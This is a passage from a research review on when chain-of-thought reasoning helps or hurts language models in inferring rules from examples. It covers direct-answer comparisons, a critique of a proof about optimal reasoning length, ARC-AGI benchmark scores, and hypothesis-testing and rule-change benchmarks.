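Other problems have no obvious shortcut because each step needs the result of the one before. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) starts from a 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu that a transformer of fixed size must fail at such chains if the prompt is long enough. For real models, the required length exceeds that of any prompt that could physically exist, so the theorem doesn't explain everyday failures. Kurtulush measured the effect of written steps directly in Qwen 2.5 7B and 32B and Llama 3.1 8B. They raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points on two sets of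 mathematics problems, but by only 0 to 4.6 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions, which mostly test knowledge. As the number of dependent steps in a problem grew, accuracy fell without written steps but stayed about the same with them.

A second reason to write out steps is that each step can be more familiar to the model than the whole problem. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the example of 7 × 26. A learner that has seen only products of single digits, multiplications by ten and additions has never seen this problem, but it can solve it by computing 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

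Both reasons concern applying a rule the model already has. Writing out its reasoning could also help the model find a rule, if it can propose and check rules without the interpreter in Qiu and colleagues' loop.

### Direct answers won on nine datasets

The largest negative result comes from *The Curse of CoT* by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *HERO'S JOURNEY*. They tested 16 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo and several small open models to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, on 8,594 problems from nine datasets. The datasets included ARC, MiniARC, MiniSCAN and List Functions, as well as some that involve translating English sentences into artificial languages. Every problem had a definite rule behind its demonstrations. The direct-answer prompt asked for the answer without any explanation, while the chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to reason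 first. Both prompts used the same demonstrations, which were input-output pairs without any reasoning.

Direct answering was on average 5.1 percentage points more accurate than chain-of-thought, a relative improvement of 20%, which implies accuracies of about 30% and 25%. It led by more over elaborate ways of reasoning, beating ReAct, in which the model alternates between thoughts and actions, by 8.0 points, and a prompt that has the model imagine three experts discussing the problem by 9.6. On MiniARC, all 16 models lost accuracy with chain-of-thought, and the average fell from 17.1% to 10.4%. The relative gap was about four times as large on symbolic puzzles as on the text datasets. Larger models sometimes did about as well with reasoning as without it. The gap widened as Zheng and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 3 to 15 on the two datasets where they could vary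 it.

A comparison like this depends on models not reasoning before they give their direct answers. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons nothing had stopped the models from reasoning in the "direct" condition. Many models do so even when the prompt forbids it. This is unlikely to undermine Zheng and colleagues' result. In Ariel and colleagues' tests, adding five examples that contained only answers cut the share of long replies on school mathematics from 43.7% to 4.0%, and Zheng and colleagues' prompts usually contained several such examples. Any hidden reasoning would also have made the two conditions more alike, so the true gap could only be larger.

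The prompt format could also have contributed to the gap. The models had to write their reasoning in one field of a rigid data format and their answer in the next. They might have reasoned better in a freer format.

### Distance or bad reasoning?

Zheng and colleagues considered several explanations, including that the reasoning separates the answer from the demonstrations. A model that answers directly continues a regular series of pairs, but several hundred words of reasoning interrupt that series. To test this, they had six models either recite one to eight Shakespeare sonnets or count down to one from a number between 50 and 400 before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this irrelevant text got longer.

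On MiniARC and on COGS, one of the translation datasets, the models nevertheless did better after irrelevant text than after their own reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer. Distance cannot explain this, so the reasoning itself must have caused some of the drop in performance.

A second test supports the same conclusion. Zheng and colleagues took the reasoning that a model had written, removed its final answer and put the rest before the demonstrations, so that the demonstrations came right before the question. The model then answered without further reasoning. Accuracy was considerably higher than with ordinary chain-of-thought, but lower than when the model did no reasoning at all.

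To locate the fault in the reasoning, Zheng and colleagues tested its two stages separately on List Functions and MiniSCAN. In one prompt the model had to state the rule, and in another it was given the true rule and had to apply it. The models were consistently worse at stating the rule. *MatheMagic* (2025) found the same imbalance with altered arithmetic, where most models did better with the rule and no examples than with 512 examples and no rule. This suggests that when a model reasons from examples alone, it often starts from a wrong rule and may then apply that rule correctly.

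### Two routes to an answer

On List Functions, the share of problems where a model got both stages right was close to its accuracy with chain-of-thought, as one would expect if it first finds a rule and then applies it. On MiniSCAN, the models got both stages right on only 5.32% of problems but answered 16.65% correctly with chain-of-thought, so in many cases they must have given the right answer without being able to state the right rule.

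Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model with chain-of-thought has two routes to an answer. The explicit route runs through the rule it writes down. The implicit route is the one it uses when it answers directly, and it remains open because the model can still see the demonstrations. In the notation of the first section, with r for the written reasoning,

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(r | x, D) · p(y | r, x, D)

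where the sum runs over everything the model might write. The last factor contains D as well as r, so nothing forces the answer to follow from the reasoning.

In one example, Llama 3.1 405B gave an answer that didn't follow its own rule. The true function returned the part of a list after the first zero, and the test input was [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93]. The model described a rule about numbers that are greater than the number after them, and wrote a Python function for it that would have returned [89, 21, 53, 40]. The model then gave the correct answer, [53, 40, 93].

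The MiniSCAN example is less convincing. The test command repeats a single content word and joins the copies with words for repeating, surrounding and swapping. The correct translation is just one word repeated, so a model that misunderstands swapping can still get it right. Some of the gap between 16.65% and 5.32% could come from problems like this, which a model can solve with only part of the rule.

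Zheng and colleagues also estimated how much each route contributes. Among the problems that models solved with chain-of-thought, a wrong stated rule with a right direct answer was 7.5 times as common as the reverse on List Functions and 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN. These ratios show which route is more reliable on its own, but not which one produced the answer. Suppose a model states the right rule for 20% of problems and answers 50% correctly without reasoning, and the two are independent. The rule would be wrong and the direct answer right in 40% of problems, and the reverse would be true in 10%, a ratio of four regardless of what happened during the reasoning.

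Other work also suggests that models can have information that their written reasoning fails to use. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026), GPT-4o had to notice that if a mapping takes a to b, it also takes b to a. It was right 9.0% of the time after reasoning in writing, barely better than guessing (6.25%), but 21.4% of the time judging by its next-token probabilities. The paper calls the difference suggestive because the samples were small and there was only one prompt. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, changed a model's activations once, just before it answered. Across 25 tasks, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's direct answers from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for chain-of-thought. But they chose the change using activations that they already knew would lead to the right answer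 to that question. The result therefore shows that one change to the activations is often enough to produce the right answer without written reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model could find that change unaided.

### When reasoning pays off

The two routes suggest a simple condition for when reasoning is worthwhile. Let q be the probability that the model writes down the right rule, a its accuracy after a right rule, b its accuracy after a wrong one and d its accuracy when answering directly. Chain-of-thought helps if

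qa + (1 − q)b > d

For example, if a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and d = 0.6, the model has to find the rule in more than 57% of problems for reasoning to help. In school mathematics the rules are familiar, so q is close to 1, while d is low because the steps depend on one another. Finding the rule for a grid puzzle is hard, so q is low, and the implicit route may do better. This may be why writing the rule first lowered GPT-4's accuracy in *MIRAGE*. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025) also reports that models did worse on scientific problems when they had to propose a rule and then apply it.

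The condition also explains why reasoning models might do better. They learn in training to propose a rule, notice when it fails and try again, which should raise q. Zheng and colleagues tested three reasoning models on one dataset of each type. The table compares these models' accuracy with that of ordinary models answering directly.

| Model | Way of answering | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average |
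|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Direct | 23.5% | 20.4% | 23.7% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Direct | 26.7% | 24.4% | 25.3% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Direct | 24.8% | 36.0% | 24.3% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 27.5% | 30.8% | 21.1% | 26.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Long reasoning | 18.7% | 13.0% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| o1-mini | Long reasoning | 30.2% | 10.6% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Long reasoning | 28.9% | 24.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |

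Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the reasoning models did no better overall, although they generated about 40 times as many tokens. But QwQ-32B and o1-mini are small models, and the fairest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. They performed equally well on average. On MiniARC, V3 scored 27.5% when answering directly and 15.4% with chain-of-thought, while R1 scored 28.9%, so training the model to reason made up for all the accuracy lost through chain-of-thought prompting.

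### Hidden rules in four games

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about reasoning models. They showed models records of games based on chess, Texas Hold'em, dice and blackjack, and asked them to state the rules behind each game. Each game combined normal rules, such as a piece moving diagonally, with special rules they had invented. GPT-4o then judged whether each stated rule meant the same as the true one, by majority vote over three attempts.

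Most models scored above 90% on the normal rules. In chess, the first special rule lets a piece move any number of squares in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 found this rule in 55% to 65% of cases, while their reasoning counterparts found it in fewer than 25%. The gap was similar in the other games.

The comparison mixes reasoning with other differences between the models. Jin and colleagues paired DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, with a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. The other reasoning models were QwQ, which also has 32 billion weights, Grok 3 Mini and OpenAI's o3. Of the reasoning models, only o3 was a leading model of its day, so its poor results are the hardest to attribute to size. GPT-4o was both a competitor and the judge, so it could have favoured rules worded as it would word them, but this would not explain DeepSeek-V3's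 lead.

The records may not have contained enough evidence either. Jin and colleagues guarantee only that each chess piece appears at least three times. Three moves of five, three and seven squares across, each with two squares up or down, would fit both the special rule and "any number of columns and exactly two rows". The two rules differ only when the straight part of the move is vertical. High scores on the normal rules are easier to explain, because a model can recognise a bishop's move without inferring anything new.

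Jin and colleagues read the reasoning of three models to find where it failed. In more than 80% of failures, the model chose a sensible question to work on but made a mistake in answering it. The most common mistake was what they call math overuse. In one example, a piece moved from b1 to i3, seven squares across and two up, as the special rule requires. The model computed the straight-line distance, about 7.28, and concluded that the piece could reach any square within a distance of about 8.

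Trying arithmetic is clearly a mistake in chess, but some of the special rules in the other games are arithmetical. In the dice game, a roll beats every other if its total is prime, and in blackjack a hand can win if its middle value is the average of the other two. A model that tries arithmetic in these games is considering the right kind of rule, even if it finds the wrong formula.

More structured prompts helped. Jin and colleagues told the models to list the relevant objects, propose rules and check them, gave them an example of reasoning without numbers, and limited them to 1,000 tokens. Accuracy on the first three special rules in chess and dice rose by 20 to 40%, and with all three measures together the reasoning models beat the ordinary ones in most games. Part of this gain may come from hints, because the instructions suggest looking for "a prime number sequence" and the example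 mentions alternating colours, both of which are among the special rules for Texas Hold'em.

### Is there an optimal length?

Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that too much reasoning must eventually do harm. They describe the model's current belief as a point in space and the right answer as another point. At step k, the remaining error is

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ

Here αₖ measures how well the question asked at step k targets the remaining error, γₖ is how far the model moves in response, and εₖ is random noise. A well-aimed step removes part of the old error but adds some new noise. They claim that the expected squared error therefore always falls to a minimum at some length N* and then rises.

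This does not follow. Suppose that γ and α are the same at every step, and write ρ = 1 − γα, b₀ for the initial squared error and σ² for the variance of the noise. Their own formula for the squared error after N steps is then

E(N) = b₀ρ²ᴺ + σ²γ²(1 − ρ²ᴺ)/(1 − ρ²)

which one can rearrange as

E(N) = F + (b₀ − F)ρ²ᴺ, with F = σ²γ²/(1 − ρ²)

Since ρ is between 0 and 1, the last term shrinks towards zero. If the error starts above F, it falls steadily towards F. Each step adds noise but also removes part of the noise from earlier steps, so the total noise stays bounded.

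With γ = 0.5, α = 0.8, σ² = 0.1 and b₀ = 1, for example, the formula gives these values:

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.000 | 0.385 | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.039 |

Jin and colleagues' formula puts the best length at four steps in this case, but the error keeps falling after the fourth. Their proof assumes that the accumulated noise grows to infinity, whereas a remark in the same appendix gives it a finite limit.

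The full version of their formula adds a term, Δ(N), for the extra error that arises when some questions are better aimed than others. They assume that Δ(N) never decreases, and the error would eventually rise if Δ(N) kept growing. But their model does not imply this growth when the steps are equal. If α varies around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, Δ(N) is 0.010 after one step and then shrinks to 0.0006, and the total error falls steadily to 0.040. The error can rise again in the model if the steps get bigger. For example, it would climb from 0.039 to 0.088 if γ increased from 0.5 to 0.9 late in the reasoning. An optimal length is therefore possible in this model, but only under conditions that Jin and colleagues would have to show hold for real models. By their own count, stopping too early or too late accounted for less than 8% of failures.

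Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, derive such conditions for a simplified case. Their transformer learns to estimate the hidden numbers of a linear regression problem from demonstrations. Its chain-of-thought is a series of estimates, each of which it writes into the prompt and uses to compute the next. Three things can happen, apart from a borderline case in which the error falls only slowly:

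- If pretraining covered enough different tasks and there are more demonstrations than unknown numbers, the error falls exponentially towards zero.
- If there are fewer demonstrations than unknowns, the error levels off above zero, because no amount of reasoning can supply information that the prompt lacks.
- If pretraining covered too few tasks, the error first falls and then rises.

The third case arises because the network's learned update is slightly wrong. Suppose the error has two parts, one starting at 1 and halving with each step, the other starting at 0.1 and growing by a tenth with each step. The total squared error falls from 1.01 to 0.025 after four steps because the first part dominates at first, but the second part keeps growing, and by step 20 the total is back up to 0.45. Takanami and Pehlevan also trained transformers with ordinary attention, which showed the same three patterns.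 The steps here are lists of numbers, so the theory is at best a guide to reasoning in words, but it attributes overthinking to what the model has already learned rather than to length itself.

### Worked steps under distribution shift

Jin et al. and Zheng et al. used examples without reasoning, whereas de Wynter's demonstrations included worked steps. In de Wynter's experiments, chain-of-thought gave the best average on four of nine tasks: reversal, the stack and both vending machine tasks. These tasks require a model to keep track of something from step to step, so the result fits the theory of serial computation.

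Chain-of-thought lost the most accuracy under distribution shift. The average slope of a straight line fitted across the five test sets was −1.4 for chain-of-thought and between −0.4 and −0.5 for the other ordinary prompts. The models may have imitated the particular steps they saw, which may not suit longer or different strings. But the slope for chain-of-thought varied a great deal (its standard deviation was 1.9), and for GPT-4o it was −2.7. When de Wynter excluded replies in the wrong format, it became hard to see that chain-of-thought was more sensitive to the shift than other prompts. Much of the extra sensitivity may therefore have come from models that failed to finish in the required form on unfamiliar inputs. This is still a failure for a user who needs precise behaviour, but it is much easier to fix than a wrong rule.

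### Which negative results still hold?

Nobody seems to have repeated Zheng and colleagues' or Jin and colleagues' experiments on the reasoning models of late 2026. The claim that reasoning generally harms induction was already doubtful for the models of 2025. DeepSeek-R1 did as well as DeepSeek-V3 did when answering directly, o3-mini solved far more of *InductionBench* than GPT-4o did, and o3 found a rule that fitted the examples in most ConceptARC puzzles. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that, on tasks with images, models that stated more accurate rules also gave more accurate answers. This is only a correlation across models, but one would expect the opposite if explicit rules generally made answers worse.

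Several teams have support for the narrower finding that asking an ordinary model to reason after seeing bare pairs often lowers its accuracy, at least in the models they tested. This may be especially true of patterns that are hard to put into words. In an artificial grammar task, for instance, a model sees strings of letters that follow hidden rules and judges whether new strings fit. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning makes models worse at this task, just as deliberate thinking makes people worse at it. A survey, *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), says reasoning can also hurt when rules have exceptions. Repeatedly revising a stated rule does not always help. On puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) found that two models often did worse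 after refining their own rules than when simply asked the question, perhaps because each rewording lost details.

Some newer models can run with or without reasoning, so comparing the two modes avoids the differences in size and training that weaken Jin and colleagues' comparison. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compared them on tasks that require exact operations on the characters of a string. With four demonstrations, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% without reasoning and 88.6% with it. Gemma 4 31B did equally well either way on four tasks that it had almost mastered. In terms of the condition above, d was already so high that reasoning could hardly add anything, while a slip in the reasoning could still make an answer wrong. Qwen's 6.6-point drop is serious where precise behaviour is needed, because it more than doubles the error rate. These tasks mainly test whether a model can apply an operation, so they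 provide little evidence about finding unknown rules.

*StemBind* (2026) comes closer to testing induction. It used visual puzzles and ten pairs of models that differ in whether they reason. Reasoning reduced the share of replies that never stated a rule from 13.2% to 10.9%. However, the share that stated a rule and later changed it rose from 7.2% to 10.9%, and models applied the right rule to the wrong part of the puzzle in 8.6 more cases per 100 items. These mistakes were twice as frequent in the longest third of the replies. Length may not be the cause, because models write more when a problem is hard. Ariel and colleagues found this in mathematics even when they asked for only the answer.

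Such comparisons are also becoming harder to run. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer allow reasoning to be switched off. An experimenter can still force a direct answer by writing its opening words for the model and cutting it off after a few more words. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, still allows reasoning to be switched off, so both methods can be tried on it. Chain-of-thought raised its score on competition mathematics by 2.7 points over direct answers it gave on request, but by 16.0 points over forced ones. Anyone who repeats the induction experiments on the newest models will have to use forced answers, or risk comparing one kind of reasoning with another.

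## How well do current systems work out unfamiliar rules?

Researchers have hardly begun to repeat the older induction experiments on the models of late 2026, but they have tested some of these models on rules invented for such tests. The longest record comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation has since released two harder versions and runs an annual competition.

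A puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might delete every shape except the largest and paint that one red. The solver must then produce the matching output grid for a new input, and gets credit only if every cell is right.

The puzzles need no specialist knowledge. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its public training puzzles cover all the basic concepts a solver needs. A hidden puzzle is therefore unfamiliar only in how it combines those concepts. Yadlowsky and colleagues' small network lacked the ability to combine familiar concepts, since it could continue a line or a wave but not their sum.

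Many odd rules fit the same few pairs of grids as the rule the puzzle's designer had in mind, so the pairs alone do not determine the rule. A system that applies a different rule gets credit only if it produces the same grid as the designer's rule. A high score therefore also shows that the system tends to choose the kinds of rules that puzzle designers choose.

### Scores on the grid puzzles

Progress was slow for years. The best competition entries solved 30% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2023 and 53% in 2024, according to ARC Prize. Ordinary language models did far worse. In June 2025, ARC Prize listed Grok 3 at 5.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released earlier that year. Claude Opus 4, a reasoning model, led the ARC-AGI-2 list with 8.6%, at $1.93 per task. Spending more did not reliably help, since o3-pro cost $7.55 per task and solved 4.9%.

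Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly after that. IntuitionLabs reports 17.6% for GPT-5.1 and 52.9% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The table shows some later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*. The last column, for the interactive ARC-AGI-3, mixes scores from two test set-ups that give very different results.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
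| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | not listed |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5% | 42.4% | not listed |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
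| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The usual human figure of 100% for ARC-AGI-2 means that each puzzle can be solved by at least some people without training, not that a typical person solves them all. A model that scores 95.8% may well do better than most individuals.

Some of the puzzles could have leaked. ARC Prize scores commercial models on 120 unpublished puzzles, but it has to send the puzzles to the developers' servers, and *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges the risk. The competition avoids this problem because entries run offline on puzzles that nobody outside ARC Prize has seen. The winning entry solved 24% in 2025, at $0.20 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the following year with 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise in scores. Developers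 may also have trained their models on many similar puzzles, which would be legitimate but would make the hidden ones more familiar.

### What raised the scores

Long reasoning was one cause. The model's weights stay fixed while it reasons, so this still counts as in-context learning, although the model learned to reason at length during earlier training.

Another was the refinement loop, which moves the checking into a separate program. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop", and that December a loop built by the company Poetiq reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2. Qiu and colleagues had used the same principle with GPT-4. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a much more elaborate version for the 2026 competition. Several copies of an open Qwen model work separately, each writing and testing programs that transform the grids. A refiner then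 inspects their solutions and revises the proposed outputs. The system scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours.

In such a loop, the language model still learns in context, because it receives the demonstrations and the results of failed programs as text. But solving the task also depends on a computer running the programs, so the score measures the combined system. Frieder also used reinforcement learning to train the weights for one of his selected entries. As far as his account shows, this training came before the test, so it doesn't change the classification.

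Program search does not require a language model. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a system with no neural network that searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the 2025 winner, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The system performs induction in the strong sense, since it produces an explicit rule and runs it, but it does not use in-context learning.

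Test-time training also falls outside the definition, because it changes the weights. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half. The training data included the demonstrations from the evaluation puzzles but not their hidden answers, and each puzzle had its own learned vector so the network could tell them apart. The network solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

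An ARC-AGI score can therefore be evidence of induction without being evidence of in-context learning. In March 2026, The Decoder attributed the near-saturation of the first two versions largely to scaffolding, the software around a model. But ARC Prize lists the later scores in the table under the names of general-purpose models, not purpose-built systems. This suggests that the models now do much of the proposing and checking in their own reasoning. As far as outsiders can tell, their weights do not change during this process.

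### Games without instructions

A grid puzzle supplies its demonstrations, but in ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released on 25 March 2026, the player has to gather evidence by acting and watching what changes. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games that give the player no instructions, rules or goals. The player has to work out both how the game works and what counts as winning. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%.

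The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The score depends on efficiency as well as completion, so a system that completes a level only after hundreds of random moves gets little credit.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September for two set-ups. In the standard one, the model selects which notes to carry forward during the game. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons.

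| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the adapter, the model scored 96.7% even at the lowest setting, so its errors in the standard set-up can't come mainly from an inability to infer the rules. More likely, it failed to keep what it had learned, or to write it down in a form it could use later. Extra reasoning helped a lot in the standard set-up, perhaps because it led to better notes. Low effort did worse than none, which resembles the older result that reasoning can hurt, but ARC Prize gives only one figure per setting.

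Other models show similar gaps. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from below 8% to 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% with it and 49.8% without. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking with 81.2%. These results still count as in-context learning because the adapter changes what the model can read, not its weights.

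With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This count excludes the thinking between actions, and the model can write thousands of words before each move. People are also much cheaper. ARC Prize paid participants about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. The model's best run cost $18,817, or at least $170 per game, since the set it played can include at most 110 of the benchmark's 135 games.

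The model's notes are some of the best evidence so far that a language model states a rule and then uses it. The notes were compact and partly symbolic. In one game, they recorded which screen coordinates rotated a mechanism and which made a part longer or shorter, followed by a sequence of planned changes. In the chain-of-thought experiments, a model could ignore the rule it had written because the demonstrations were still in the prompt, but in the standard set-up for these games, the model has only its notes from earlier turns and whatever it can work out again from the current screen. When ARC Prize let the model run code, it wrote a small program for each game, including one that checked its predictions against what happened next.

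Several models that do well on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 fail at the games of ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small solves 81.7% of the puzzles but scores 2.55% on the games, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash shows a similar pattern. Poor note-taking or planning may explain part of the gap. But the games also require a player to choose informative actions, which the puzzles do not test because they supply the demonstrations.

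### Looking for evidence against a hypothesis

Psychologists have studied this ability since 1960, when Peter Wason introduced the 2-4-6 task. The experimenter says the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. The participant proposes other triples, hears whether each one fits, and eventually states the rule. Many people suspect "even numbers increasing by two" and try triples such as 8, 10, 12. These always fit, because the actual rule allows any increasing sequence.

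The triple 8, 10, 12 is a positive test, meaning a case that fits the current hypothesis. A negative test is a case that does not fit it, such as 3, 7, 20. Here the answer is also yes, so the rule must allow more than even numbers increasing by two, and the hypothesis is false. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that positive tests can also falsify a hypothesis if it is too broad. If the participant suspects "any increasing sequence" and the rule is "even numbers increasing by two", then 3, 7, 20 is a positive test and the answer is no. But if the hypothesis is too narrow and lies entirely within the true rule, the answer to every positive test is yes, and only a negative test can expose the error.

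*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) has 100 games of the second kind. It uses categories of things instead of numbers, because models have probably read about the original task. The model might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a *Tarsius glis* (a small primate), all of them vertebrates, when the hidden rule is "animals". It has up to 20 turns, and in each it can test three more items or guess the rule. A second copy of the same model judges the tests and guesses.

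GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of games, GPT-OSS-120B in 68% and GLM-5 in 58%. The best model without long reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 41%, and the other models without it scored 33% to 35%. Two small reasoning models did even worse, with Qwen3.5-9B at 21% and GPT-5-Nano at 12%. These scores are low for a fairly forgiving game. A player who assumed the rule was a category and guessed wider and wider ones could usually get from "dogs" to "animals" within 20 turns.

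The models that used positive tests most often tended to succeed least (a rank correlation of −0.78 across the 12 models). Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without long reasoning. Mistakes by the judging copy had no clear effect on success. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore call negative testing the primary driver of success, but a correlation can't establish this, because a more capable model may both test more widely and draw better conclusions. GPT-OSS-20B falsified its hypotheses most often, with 59% of its tests, but GPT-5.2-Chat and GPT-OSS-120B had the highest success rates. An experiment that forced the same model to use more negative tests would be better evidence.

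In failed games, models more often held hypotheses that fit some of the items covered by the true rule but missed others and included items the rule excludes. They also drifted towards hypotheses about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". At least one such hypothesis appeared in 92% of GPT-5.2-Chat's failed games and 98% of GLM-5's. Some of this may result from failure rather than cause it. A failed game lasts until the turns run out, so there are more chances for a strange hypothesis, and a player who has already tried the sensible ones has reason to try others.

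The models in this study are older than the ones that now solve ARC-AGI-3, so their success rates are little evidence of how well the best current models would do. To do well in ARC-AGI-3's games, a model has to find out where its ideas about them are wrong. But a wrong idea about a game usually becomes apparent when a move fails, whereas a hypothesis that is too narrow can keep producing correct predictions indefinitely.

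### Rules that change without notice

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models, including two from the GPT-6 family, on rules that change partway through. An agent handles a series of cases in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. Each case consists of eight numbers, called fields, and the agent picks one of four actions, ranging from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule combines some of the fields into a score, and a higher score calls for stronger action.

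The rule belongs to one of four families, which the prompt describes without revealing which one applies. Suppose three fields matter, and their values relative to their thresholds are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.3. The table shows the result before a final rescaling.

| Family | How the fields combine | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | A weighted sum, so a high value can make up for a low one | 0.23 with equal weights that sum to one and thresholds at zero |
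| Conjunctive | Every condition must hold, so the weakest field decides | −0.2 |
| Disjunctive | One condition is enough, so the strongest field decides | 0.6 |
| Lexicographic | Fields have an order of priority, and the first clear one decides | 0.3 if the third field comes first |

Each of the 256 episodes has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may probe the rule by inventing up to 16 cases and learning how good each action would be for them. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without warning. A new field replaces one of the relevant ones, and another field reverses its effect, so that high values now call for weaker action. The agent keeps the results of its probes, but by default the batch cases disappear from its context once it has answered them, leaving only the payoffs.

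The main measure, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for actions that are nearly as good as the best one:

calibrated accuracy = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Here p is the average payoff on a scale from the worst action (0) to the best (1), and b is the average payoff from random choices on the same scale. If random choices earn 0.4 and the agent earns 0.8, its calibrated accuracy is (0.8 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 67%.

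| Model | Best action chosen | Calibrated accuracy | Distinct probes per episode | Score for naming what changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5% | 67.3% | 88 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.7% | 61.9% | 99 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58.0% | 52.9% | 113 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.0% | 37.7% | 42 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 46.5% | 35.1% | 23 | 10.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 38.0% | 20.6% | 13 | 10.3% |
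| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.2% | 12.3% | 8 | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 8.1% | 5 | 6.3% |

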